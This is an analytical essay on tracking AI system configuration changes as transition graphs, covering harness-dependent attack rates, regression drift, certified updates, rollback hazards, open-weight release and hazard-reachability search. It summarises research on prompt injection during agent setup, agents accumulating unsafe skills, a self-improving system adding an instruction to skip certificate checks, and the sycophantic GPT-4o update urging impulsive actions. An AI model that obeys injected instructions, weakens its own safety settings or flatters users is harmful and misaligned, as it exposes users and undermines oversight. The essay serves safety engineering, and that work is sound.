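Moving GLM-5.2 from Nanobot to OpenClaw more than quadruples its attack success rate. A functional test would not have detected the increase, because the model completed at least 92% of its ordinary jobs in every harness. An analyst also can't apply a standard correction for each harness, because the effect depends on the model. Hermes is safer than OpenClaw for three of the four models but more dangerous for DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 is the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 is the safest in Hermes and OpenClaw.

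The three harnesses differ in many ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate which setting is responsible. In every harness, the attacks worked best during setup, when untrusted instructions led the agent to weaken a security setting as part of work it had permission to do. On the transition graph, these attacks are edges that an outsider triggers.

### Memory and skills that accumulate

Learned strategies, like notes and long memories, can make an agent less cautious as they accumulate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B drew general strategies from its past work and kept them in its context. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

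*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tracked skills from one session to the next in 21 combinations of agent and learning method, where the agents' experience included malicious tasks. Agents in all 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In 19, agents later retrieved one, and in 15, the skill caused harm in a new session. Learning also made the agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a team might keep it switched on. All 21 used the same model, so the exact counts may not hold for other models.

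A stored item that is harmless when the agent saves it can become harmful when the agent uses it for something else. Chen and colleagues therefore call for two checks, one when an update enters the agent's stored state and one when the agent reuses it. A check only at saving would miss a note about one customer that the agent later applies to all customers.

Bad changes can also outlast the conditions that produced them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that rewrites its own agents. Its practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Testing only the latest round would have examined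 the wrong edge of the transition graph, because the instruction was added in an earlier round.

### Regression sets and drift

The simplest tool for judging an edge is a regression set, a fixed collection of requests that the team runs before and after every change. In Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deploying language models, the recommendation is to pair it with a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. They also define a measure of behavioural drift between versions t and t+1:

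D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, and g(x) is the type of outcome: the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person, or authorises an action. In practice, D is the share of requests in the regression set whose outcome type changes.

Suppose the support agent's regression set has 200 hostile emails, and the company is choosing between two new models. Model A changes the outcome on 12 emails: it obeys six that the old model refused and refuses six that the old model obeyed. Model B changes the outcome on only six, and it obeys all six where the old model refused. The drift is 12/200 = 6% for A and 6/200 = 3% for B. But B is worse despite its lower drift, because it obeys six more hostile emails than the old model, while A obeys the same number.

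With only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, the relation is easy to write down. If a is the share of requests that go from safe to unsafe and b the share that go the other way, then

drift = a + b, and change in the unsafe rate = a − b.

Drift therefore limits how far the rate can have moved on those requests, but it doesn't give the direction. In Kaya's results, an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B changed the verdict on 10.1% of prompts, with no significant change in the rate. With the 4-bit copy and the jailbreak prompts, 54 of 400 verdicts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way, a drift of 16.8% and a fall in compliance of 10.3 points. If each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. A team should report a and b separately and look at every case in a, because the six emails that A newly obeys may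 be worse than the six it newly refuses.

The measure has limitations that Abbas and colleagues partly acknowledge. If both versions answer an email but the new answer contains another customer's address, the drift is still zero because the type of outcome is the same, so someone has to score the content too. Zero drift on a small set is also weak evidence of no change. If 200 randomly chosen emails show no change, the true drift could still be about 1.5%, or 15 emails a day for an agent that handles a thousand.

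A fixed set of test prompts also doesn't change as attackers adapt. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged extra skills into several open models and tested the results with both fixed harmful prompts and attacks that search for wording that works. Some merged models appeared equally safe on the fixed prompts but differed widely under attack. Much of the weakness was already present in the original models, so comparing old and new versions on fixed prompts could have shown no problem even though both were vulnerable.

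### Certified regions for updates

For one kind of edge, it is possible to prove that a property survives. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, treat a model's parameters as a point θ in a space with one dimension per parameter. They look for a connected region T around that point such that every θ′ in T satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

The function φ scores the model's output on an input x with correct answer y, and lower scores are better. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the condition means that the average error rate stays at or below δ.

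Once the region T is known, any training method can propose an update. If the new parameters fall inside T, the system accepts them. If they fall outside, it moves them to a point in T, ideally the nearest. With a single parameter at 0.50 and a certified region from 0.45 to 0.60, a proposal of 0.70 would become 0.60. Real models need a range for every parameter at once, or a more complicated shape. If several properties need protecting, the update has to stay where all their regions overlap.

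The certified property is therefore invariant under these updates. The proof doesn't depend on the new training data, so it covers even data that an attacker chose. If rounding the weights for a compressed copy kept them inside T, the copy would have the property too.

However, the guarantee covers only what φ measures, and φ is an average. A support agent certified at 5% error could start failing on a different 5% of emails, including the hostile ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the average from a finite sample, so the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. The region may also be too small to be useful, since one that contains only the current parameters is valid but forbids all learning. Their experiments include image recognition and hate speech classification, where error rates are easy to define. A requirement such as "the agent never sends a stranger a private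 record" is much harder to turn into φ. The proof also doesn't cover new tools, prompts or memories, because they don't change the parameters.

### What a new configuration can inherit

Let R be the set of configuration fields that affect a test result, and K the set of fields that an edge changes. A sensible rule is that the result still holds after the change if R and K have no field in common.

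Suppose a test shows that the support agent's payment software rejects any refund above $50. That result depends on the payment software and its settings, so it survives a change of model. A test showing that the agent ignores hostile emails depends on the model, the prompt, the memory and the harness, and almost no interesting edge leaves all four unchanged. Results about limits that software enforces outside the model are therefore the most reusable.

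| Edge | What the new node can inherit | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, fine-tuning or merge | Tests of limits enforced outside the model | All behaviour, in the live harness |
| New harness | Tests of the model alone, without tools | All agent behaviour and all enforced limits |
| Quantised copy | Enforced limits; probably findings that the model lacks dangerous knowledge | Refusals and hostile inputs, paired with the original |
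| New prompt or role | Enforced limits; tests of the model without the prompt | Behaviour in the new role |
| More memory or new skills | Enforced limits, if the agent can't edit them | Behaviour, on frozen copies at regular intervals |
| Certified parameter update | Enforced limits and the certified property | All other behaviour |
| Change to a field outside every R, such as billing | All results | A short regression run to check that R was right |

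New models, fine-tuning, merges and new harnesses need a full new evaluation of behaviour. A shorter evaluation is easier to justify for compressed copies and changes to prompts or memory, because the team can run the old and new versions side by side and concentrate on the differences. If the comparison shows a clear rise in unsafe outcomes, the full evaluation is still needed. When earlier results don't carry over, the node's label is "unknown" until the new tests are complete.

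The rule's weak point is R, because people tend to leave fields out of it. Few reviewers would have listed "journal or grant application" among the fields that decide whether an agent falsifies data. When a test is cheap, rerunning it is better than arguing about R. Li and colleagues spent roughly $1,500 to $2,500 on model access to run ODCV-Bench on 21 models, or about $100 per model.

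## Modelling rollbacks and changes that cannot be undone

When tests or users find a problem with a new configuration, the usual remedy is a rollback, a change meant to restore an earlier version or setting. Companies often need rollbacks. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

On a transition graph, a rollback is a new edge with its own trigger, guard, duration and target. Suppose an engineer gives the support agent a new model on Monday and puts the old one back on Friday. Any notes the new model wrote remain, so the rollback edge ends at a node with the old model and the new notes, a combination nobody has tested.

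A rollback edge can also disappear. By default, the agent harness Hermes keeps at most 20 saved copies per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. A model provider may retire the version a company was counting on. A change that was reversible in March can therefore become irreversible by June, even if nobody changes the system. The record for a rollback edge should include an expiry date.

### What a rollback leaves behind

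Few researchers have built rollback into agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any form of it. Those 27 cover three operations: correcting a fact stored inside the agent, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Undoing an outside effect is the rarest of the three, and no mechanism inside the agent can do it alone.

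| Left behind | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that the withdrawn version wrote | Restore a frozen copy, and lose what the agent has learned since |
| Messages sent | An email containing a customer's record | A correction or an apology; the recipient still has the email |
| Data written | Refunds entered in a bank's system | A reversing entry, if the bank accepts one |
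| Credentials issued | A cloud password the agent requested | Revoke it, if anybody knows it exists |
| Successor models | A model trained on the withdrawn version's outputs | Retrain it without those outputs, or withdraw it too |

The condition in the credentials row matters, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. An agent requests a new cloud credential and crashes before recording its identifier. The rollback returns the agent to the moment before the request, so it requests and receives a second credential. The agent keeps track of the second credential, but the first still works and nobody is tracking it.

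An agent's memory is hard to clean because the agent writes new notes based on old ones. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, but a recovery has to address every place where the bad influence could resurface. They found little research on repairing notes derived from corrupted ones, or on retesting an agent after it resumes learning. Similarly, withdrawing a model doesn't change the weights of later models that learned from its outputs, though a provenance graph would at least identify those models.

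Some of what a rollback leaves behind doesn't appear in any settings file. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include the model server's cache among these leftovers. The cache holds intermediate calculations for text the model has already read. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tested whether a stale cache matters by keeping the text identical at the moment of decision and varying only the cache. Across seven families of open models, leftovers from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 test cases, even though the attacker's text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache reduced this to zero. Servers that reuse a cache only when it matches the text in the current request don't have the problem, so a node for a long-running agent should record whether the agent's server does this check.

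### Full and partial rollback

A full rollback restores every part of an earlier configuration, and a partial rollback restores some parts and leaves the others as they are. Suppose m settings have changed since the last saved copy, one at a time. The system has then been in m + 1 configurations. A full rollback returns it to the first of them. A partial rollback can end in any of

2ᵐ − 2

mixtures of old and new settings, of which only m − 1 existed along the way. With five changed settings there are 30 mixtures, and 26 of them are new.

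Restoring a complete, previously safe configuration adds no new combination of settings, but restoring only part of it can. Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from some files, scans them and records that they passed. A rollback then restores the infected files but keeps the scan record. The agent may release these files because it has a genuine record of a passed scan. If the record had included a hash of the scanned files, comparing it with the restored files would have revealed the mismatch.

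Some products offer partial rollback. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore their files, the task history, or both. Wu and colleagues tested how often such choices cause problems. They ran 347 tasks in each of five systems, restored one randomly chosen saved copy per run, and checked what had been restored. The table gives the number of runs, out of 347, with each problem.

| System | What it saves | Internal state missing | Restored parts inconsistent | Outside world had changed |
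|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent framework's own state | 300 | 0 | 99 |
| CrewAI | The agent framework's own state | 328 | 0 | 0 |
| Hermes | Project files | 254 | 240 | 44 |
| Cline | Project files, linked to task history | 284 | 249 | 0 |
| E2B | The whole sandbox, with running programs | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Only E2B saves everything inside its boundary, and it had neither of the internal problems. A run counted if the affected state could change the task's outcome in any way, so these counts are not rates of security breaches. They also don't rank the systems fairly, because each system saved copies on a different schedule. But when the researchers picked 30 of the problems and tried to build an attack on each, all 30 attacks worked.

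The last column shows the assumption behind a full rollback, which is that the outside world has not changed. Let s be the restored state and W the outside world, and let Γ(s, W) equal 1 when every outside fact that s depends on is true in W. Γ was 1 when the system saved the copy, but W may have changed by the time of the rollback. For example, a restored list of staff who may receive confidential documents can include somebody who has since left the company. The old configuration's hazard label therefore still applies only if the outside facts behind it still hold, and a sensible guard on a rollback edge is to check those facts again.

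A rollback can also give a system another attempt at a guard it failed. Suppose a randomised test catches a certain defect 90% of the time. If each failure leads to a rollback and another try, the chance that the defect gets through within ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Wu and colleagues call this retry amplification. The remedy is to store failed results where the rollback can't erase them.

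### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, whose rollout had finished on 25 April 2025, because of the live model's behaviour and the backlash from users, not because of its own tests. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes from the company's account, the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and a small user trial suggested that users liked the model, although some expert testers had found it slightly off.

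OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday, to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The rollback thus began after a delay of about three days and took at least part of another day to finish.

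A graph represents this with three edges, one each for the update, the prompt change and the rollback. The prompt change limited the damage before the slower rollback could restore the old model, but it also created a new combination, the new model with a revised prompt. If that prompt had stayed in place after the rollback, the old model would have run with instructions meant for the new one. During the rollback, the service occupied at least two nodes because free and paying users had different models.

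The rollback restored the earlier model, but it could not undo anything people did that weekend on the model's encouragement. OpenAI lists urging impulsive actions and fuelling anger among the update's effects. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare effect could have touched many of them. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, recommends keeping the rollback of a model and the rollback of outside data separately auditable, which would at least stop a company from treating the first as proof of the second.

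### Rolling back when something crashes

Suppose a robot is testing a new version of its grasping skill, and the program that monitors the trial crashes. The new version controls the arm, but the deployment record contains no successful deployment. Web companies usually let the new version run until somebody decides what to do, because a half-finished update is better than an outage. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) consider this the wrong default for a robot arm.

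Their design, from September 2026, calls the period between switching a version on and recording the final outcome a provisional state. It works as follows:

1. Before the switch, the system prepares an undo step that contains a copy of the old setting.
2. The provisional state has a deadline, by which the system must either confirm the new version or undo it.
3. If anything goes wrong in the meantime, the system runs the undo step.
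4. Only after that attempt does it write the final record, which is "rolled back" if the undo worked and "failed" if the undo itself crashed.

A system that wrote "rolled back" first could crash before doing it, and the record would then be false. (The name "audit-first" is confusing, since the record comes last. It means that the live system has to be brought into line with the record.)

Qin and colleagues injected failures at 12 points, four in the monitoring, four in the undo step and four in the writing of the record. At each point, they ran 50 trials with their design and 50 with a version that skips the undo step. The live state and the record agreed in all 600 trials with their design and in 200 of the 600 without the undo step.

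Agreement between the record and the system's actual state is a weaker result than restoring the old version. In 200 of the 600 successful trials, the undo step had crashed, the new version was still running, and the record correctly showed "failed". The old version was restored in the other 400. The comparison design never restored it, and its 200 agreements were the same crashed-undo cases. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the gap follows from the set-up, because a system without an undo step can't restore the old version. The trials do show that the software behaved as designed at every point tested, with 95% of trials finishing within 335 milliseconds.

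The design does not cover a crash in which the operating system kills the whole process between the undo and the final record. The undo existed only in memory, so it is lost, and the record may still list the trial as running. Someone then has to inspect the system and repair it by hand. Qin and colleagues suggest fixing this with a journal on disk that the system replays when it restarts.

Writing the record last isn't enough to make recovery safe for payments, messages and other effects on outside services. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows and made each one fail between the action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. An agent that acts first may pay twice, while one that records first may never pay.

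The outside service can help by refusing a second request with the same identifier. However, *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents write different requests after a restore, which duplicate checks don't catch. It would be safer for the harness to create the identifier and store it where a rollback can't change it before the agent makes the request. Another approach is to save a compensating action for every remote change, such as a refund for a payment, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several such tools and concludes that, with all of them, somebody still has to reconcile the effects already released.

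A provisional state needs its own hazard label on the graph, like any other intermediate configuration. When a transition is recorded as "failed", the system may be in the old configuration, the new one or something in between, so the analyst should use the worst of their labels.

### Why one rollback in five failed

In an April 2026 study of robot upgrades, Qin and colleagues tested how often rollback worked when conditions drifted after an upgrade had gone live. They added noise to the sensors, delayed the motors, changed where objects appeared, or did all of these at once. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.8% of cases according to the abstract, and in 79.6% of 240 attempts according to the results. Success rates ranged only from 78.3% to 81.7% across these conditions, so no single kind of drift explains the failures.

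The study doesn't report why the rest failed. An appendix lists general ways a rollback can fail: corrupted state, mismatched dependencies, a late trigger, and the loss of conditions needed for a safe stop. Late triggers and poor preparation are plausible causes here, because the success rate would fall to 58.3% without the check on recoverability before activation and to 52.1% without monitoring after activation. The researchers estimated both figures from the full system's logs instead of running the experiment again.

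A rollback that can fail needs two edges on the graph, one to the intended configuration and one to wherever a failed attempt leaves the system, which is often an unknown node. An analyst who draws only the first edge is assuming that the rollback always works.

### Releasing open weights

A change from c to c′ is irreversible if no sequence of later changes leads from c′ back to c. Some irreversible changes are good, such as deleting a customer's data at their request. The danger is making such a change and then learning that c′ had the wrong hazard label.

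The release of open weights is the main example of a change to an AI model that cannot be undone. The developer can take down the download page, but everybody who has copied the weights still has them. Each copy is the core of a separate system, whose owner chooses the harness, tools and safeguards. The owner can also fine-tune, merge or compress the model, any of which can weaken its safety behaviour. The developer has no technical guard on the edges that represent these changes. It can publish a better version, and a licence may restrain companies that fear a lawsuit, but neither alters a copy that somebody already has. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on servers under its control. If it had released the update as open weights, the rollback would have reached only the people who chose to install the older version.

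The test before a release therefore has to cover more than the model as published. If E is the set of changes an owner could make, the released configuration r counts as hazardous when

Reach_E(r) ∩ H ≠ ∅,

that is, when some series of owners' changes leads from r to a hazard. Refusal tests on the original model carry little weight here, because an owner can train the refusals away. Tests of what the model knows and can do carry much more.

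If H includes every misuse, almost any useful model could fail this standard, since somebody can build something harmful with it. This objection is much weaker if H includes only serious harms that the release makes substantially easier than existing tools do. A hazard test also leaves out the benefits of open release. For example, much of the evidence on how fine-tuning and compression affect safety comes from models whose weights were public.

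### Marking regions with no way back

To find the irreversible parts of a graph, an analyst first chooses a set G of safe configurations that the team would be content to return to. The analyst then works backwards along the edges from G and marks every node from which some path leads into it. The unmarked nodes form the region with no way back:

N = {c ∈ C : Reach(c) ∩ G = ∅}

Suppose a developer has three switches: whether the weights are public, whether its hosted service is on, and whether a safety filter is on. The developer can turn the service and the filter on and off, but can't make public weights private again. There are eight configurations and 20 directed edges. If G contains the two private configurations with the filter on, the backward search marks all four private configurations and none of the public ones. Four edges lead from marked to unmarked nodes, one for each setting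 of the service and the filter. These edges need the strictest guards, because a team that crosses one can't go back if a later test goes badly.

The result depends on G. It is better for G to include every configuration that the team would accept and that has good evidence of safety, and to leave out unknown nodes. If G contained only the exact starting configuration, an agent that saves notes could leave G permanently on its first day, and the marking would be useless.

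The marking also depends on which rollback edges the analyst trusts. It needs to be repeated whenever a rollback edge expires, since retiring an old model version can add nodes to N. A second search that leaves out every untested rollback is worth the small extra effort. Any node that drops out of the marked set in that search has a way back only if an untested rollback works.

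## Finding the hazardous configurations that can be reached

Once an analyst has labelled the nodes and recorded the edges, including rollbacks, a computer can search for dangerous routes. The program needs the starting configuration, the edge records and the hazard test h. It uses the edge records to work out the possible next configurations as it searches, so the analyst doesn't have to draw the whole graph.

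### Searching forward from the start

Breadth-first search looks at every configuration one change away from the start, then every configuration two changes away, and so on:

```
queue = [c₀]
visited = {c₀}
while queue is not empty:
    remove the first configuration c from queue
    if h(c) = 1: report c as a reachable hazard
    for each allowed change from c to some c′:
        if c′ is not in visited:
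            add c′ to visited
            predecessor[c′] = (c, this change)
            add c′ to the end of queue
```

The queue holds configurations that the program has found but not yet examined. Because staff can turn a switch on and off repeatedly, the program uses the visited set to avoid examining the same configurations endlessly. The predecessor entries record how the program reached each configuration. To print the path to a hazard, the program follows these entries back to c₀ and reverses the order.

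Configurations leave the queue in the order they joined it, so the path printed for each hazard has the fewest possible changes, though it may not be the most likely path. When the queue is empty, the program has listed every reachable hazard. An extra line can list the reachable nodes whose hazard label is unknown.

The program examines each configuration and each edge once. The system with 20 switches has about a million configurations and 21 million edges, which a laptop can handle in minutes if h is a simple rule.

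### A rollback that reaches the hazard

With guards on turning sending on and on removing approval, the support agent could not reach the hazard. Now suppose the harness keeps the sending setting in a tool file, saves the previous version of that file, and lets engineers roll it back. A configuration then needs three digits, (S, A, P):

- S is 1 if sending is on.
- A is 1 if approval is on. (The earlier two-digit labels used 1 for approval *off*.)
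- P is 1 if sending is on in the previous version of the tool file.

The agent starts at (0,1,0), and any configuration with S = 1 and A = 0 is hazardous. There are five possible changes.

| Change | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn sending on | A = 1 | S becomes 1, P becomes 0 |
| Turn sending off | None | S becomes 0, P becomes 1 |
| Remove approval | S = 0 | A becomes 0 |
| Restore approval | None | A becomes 1 |
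| Roll back the tool file | None | S and P swap values |

The search runs as follows.

| Configuration examined | Changes from the start | New configurations found |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 0 | (1,1,0) by turning sending on; (0,0,0) by removing approval |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | (0,1,1) by turning sending off |
| (0,0,0) | 1 | None |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | (0,0,1) by removing approval |
| (0,0,1) | 3 | (1,0,0) by rolling back the tool file |
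| (1,0,0), hazardous | 4 | None |

Six of the eight configurations are reachable, including the hazard (1,0,0). The two unreachable configurations, (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), have sending on in both versions of the file, which no sequence of changes from this starting configuration can produce.

The path to the hazard has four changes. First, staff turn sending on while approval is on. They then turn sending off, so the saved file now has sending on. Next, they remove approval, which the guard allows because sending is off. Finally, an engineer rolls back the tool file, perhaps because another tool has broken. The rollback is partial, so it turns sending back on but leaves approval off, and nobody checks the messages.

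Without the rollback edge, the same search finds five configurations, none of them hazardous. The guards work for every change they cover, but the company made the hazard reachable when it added rollback to recover from mistakes.

Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, found a similar pattern in a simulated chemical plant. They asked whether an attacker with a foothold in the office network could rupture the reactor. The search program found no route when their model contained only attacks and equipment faults, but it found one after they added the plant's safety procedures. When a pressure sensor fails, the procedure tells an operator to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation. Connecting the workstation puts it within the attacker's reach, and the attacker uses it to load a false pressure setting. The researchers then replayed the route step by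 step on a test bench.

### Searching backward from the hazard

Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Janice Stolzy worked on a method that starts from hazardous states and traces backward. *Safety Analysis Using Petri Nets* (Leveson and Stolzy, 1987) applies it to safety-critical real-time systems, and an earlier conference paper, *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets*, sets out the steps.

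A Petri net is a diagram of conditions and events. Tokens mark the conditions that currently hold, and each event removes some tokens and adds others. Leveson and Stolzy search backward from the hazard by swapping the inputs and outputs of every event. This reversed search reaches the original starting state if and only if the hazard is reachable from that state.

Their example is a railway crossing, where the hazard is a train on the crossing while the gate is up. They leave every other condition open, so one partial description covers many states. They also don't always search all the way back. They can stop at a "critical state", from which one path leads to high risk and another doesn't, and rule out the bad path there. They argue that this does no harm if the system could never have reached that state. That is reasonable for a railway gate, but a company that updates its agent every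 week has more reason to finish the search, because each needless restriction burdens it.

For the support agent, the search begins from two hazardous configurations, (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). The only way into (1,0,0) is a rollback from (0,0,1), and no other configuration leads to (1,0,1). From (0,0,1), the search goes back through (0,1,1) and (1,1,0) to the start. By then it has found seven configurations, one more than the whole forward search, because it includes two that the agent can never be in. The backward graph can therefore be larger than the forward one even when the hazard is reachable, although Leveson and Stolzy write that it can't. They do warn that it may be larger, or even infinite, when the hazard is unreachable.

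Without the rollback edge, no change leads into either hazardous configuration, so backward search stops after examining those two, while forward search examines five.

Backward search is a good choice when the list of hazards is short and a few settings define each one. One backward search also covers every possible starting configuration, which helps a company that runs an agent for hundreds of customers with different settings. But the analyst must be able to reverse each edge, which is awkward for a change such as "install whatever version the provider now offers". Forward search needs only the changes as they normally happen and a test that can label one configuration at a time. It is usually better for a single live system with many possible hazards, and it never examines configurations the system can't reach.

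### Permissions that combine

A hazard can also be spread across several agents. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The counterexample still shows that checking each agent separately can't certify the group as safe.

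A transition graph of configurations can express a rule with two conditions because each node records the whole set of capabilities, which a graph with one node per capability and edges between single capabilities can't do. However, n capabilities may require up to 2ⁿ nodes. Spera uses a method called closure, which needs less computation. The program starts with the capabilities that the agents hold, applies every rule whose conditions are all met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of capabilities plus the total length of the rules.

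Closure is fast because it assumes that agents never lose a capability, but a real system's settings can be switched on and off repeatedly. For the support agent without its rollback edge, closure would report the hazard because sending can be on and approval can be off, even though the guards prevent both from being true at once. Closure is still useful as a first pass because no path exists to a hazard it doesn't report. A full search must then check whether the hazards it does report can be reached.

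Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks contained a step with several prerequisites. Rules with more than one condition are therefore common, though the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

Permissions with usage limits also break the assumption behind closure, as Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) show with an example in *Agenra*. An agent has two permissions, the first for one deletion of file B and the second for one deletion of file A. For each action, the system checks the permissions in order and uses the first that fits. Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time. Widening the permission has therefore blocked a legitimate job and allowed a forbidden one. A node for such an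 agent has to record how much of each permission is left.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a test for companies with many agents. It uses a second graph, whose nodes are agents. An arrow runs from U to V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can message each other, and if the permissions involved span a wide enough part of the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" combines its own permissions with those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. If A(V) is the set of actions that V may take, then

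E(U) = the union of A(V) over U itself and every agent V reachable from U.

The same breadth-first search can find the reachable agents. Parisel scores the span between two actions by multiplying the distance between their resources in the company's hierarchy by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. For example, if the closest shared unit of a sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering resource is one level below the top, the distance is 1/8 and the sensitivity factor is 1.75, which gives a score of 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

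In Parisel's invented example, one agent requests access to a release and another decides on the request. The requester writes evidence into a queue that the decider reads, and the decider's approval gives the requester its access. Both agents score 0.21875, well within the single-agent limit of 0.5. But the requester can influence the decision about its own access, which Parisel calls decision manipulation. In a second pair, the agent that approves access also influences the agent that will use it. All four agents are within the limit when checked individually.

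The threshold for drawing an arrow in this example is also 0.21875, so both pairs only just appear on the graph. A slightly higher threshold would have removed both warnings. Parisel proves that lowering the threshold can only add warnings, so rerunning the test with a lower value is worthwhile.

Parisel's model describes one fixed set of permissions, with no time or workflow state. A transition graph can represent changes in permissions if each node records every agent's permissions and h returns 1 when some pair triggers a warning. The program then runs a small search over agents at each node of the larger search. With ten agents and five permissions each, the small search needs at most 2,250 permission comparisons to find the arrows between agents. The larger search may have to cover 2⁵⁰ configurations, more than a quadrillion.

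### How hard the search can get

Breadth-first search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but a short description can define an enormous graph. Podder and colleagues prove that deciding whether a path exists in their model is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the length of the description, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases. They do this by showing that their model can represent any problem in classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Switches with guarded changes can also represent any such problem, so finding a path in a transition graph defined by them is just as hard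 in the worst case.

Real cases can be much easier. The model of the chemical plant had 19 attack nodes, 32 faults and about 190 steps in its safety procedures, and the search took 0.8 seconds. Searching 192 versions of different sizes took between 0.004 and 1,592 seconds each, and doubling the length of the path multiplied the time by about eight. In 30 minutes, the search could handle paths of up to around 5,000 steps. Few companies will change an AI system that many times before they replace it. The search is fast partly because it uses an algorithm called A*, which first examines the states with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining.

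If a system can create new parts without limit, even unlimited computing time may not be enough to determine whether it can reach a hazardous configuration. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a table of access rights in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), with a row for each user or process and a column for each file or other object. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. Their "safety problem" is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't have it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

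The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Each process stands for one cell on the machine's tape. The rights in the table record the symbol in each cell, which cell the machine is reading and what state it is in. Ownership rights link each cell to the next, and a command creates a new process whenever the machine needs more tape. The forbidden right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

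Without commands that create things, there are only finitely many tables and the problem becomes decidable, though it is still PSPACE-complete. Harrison and colleagues also give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but they consider such systems unrealistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in a proof about these systems.)

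An AI agent that can start subagents, each able to start more, has something close to a create command. Capping the number of subagents makes the agent's graph finite again. Harrison and colleagues also stress that their result does not rule out settling the question for a particular system, and a company usually needs to settle it for only one.

*SoK* (2025), a review of security research, similarly proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether its behaviour will stay within a fixed set of permissions whatever input it receives. This affects the labelling of nodes more than the search for paths. Enforcing limits with software outside the agent avoids the problem.

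### Symbolic search and depth limits

Symbolic search stores a set of configurations as a formula instead of a list. In the system with 20 switches, "sending on and approval off" describes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 configurations, and the program can process them all together. Let Rᵢ be the set of configurations within i changes of the start, and let Post(Rᵢ) be everything that one more change can produce from them. The program calculates

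Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Post(Rᵢ)

and stops when the set no longer grows. For the support agent with its rollback edge, the final set is "S and P are not both 1", one short condition that covers all six reachable configurations.

Analysts can use existing *model checkers*, which do similar exhaustive searches, instead of writing such a program. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how to apply them to agents by attaching facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded" to each state. Using formulas instead of a list helps most when the settings follow a regular pattern, because an irregular set may need a formula about as long as the list. The hazard test must also be a formula, so symbolic search helps little when someone has to run the AI model to label each node.

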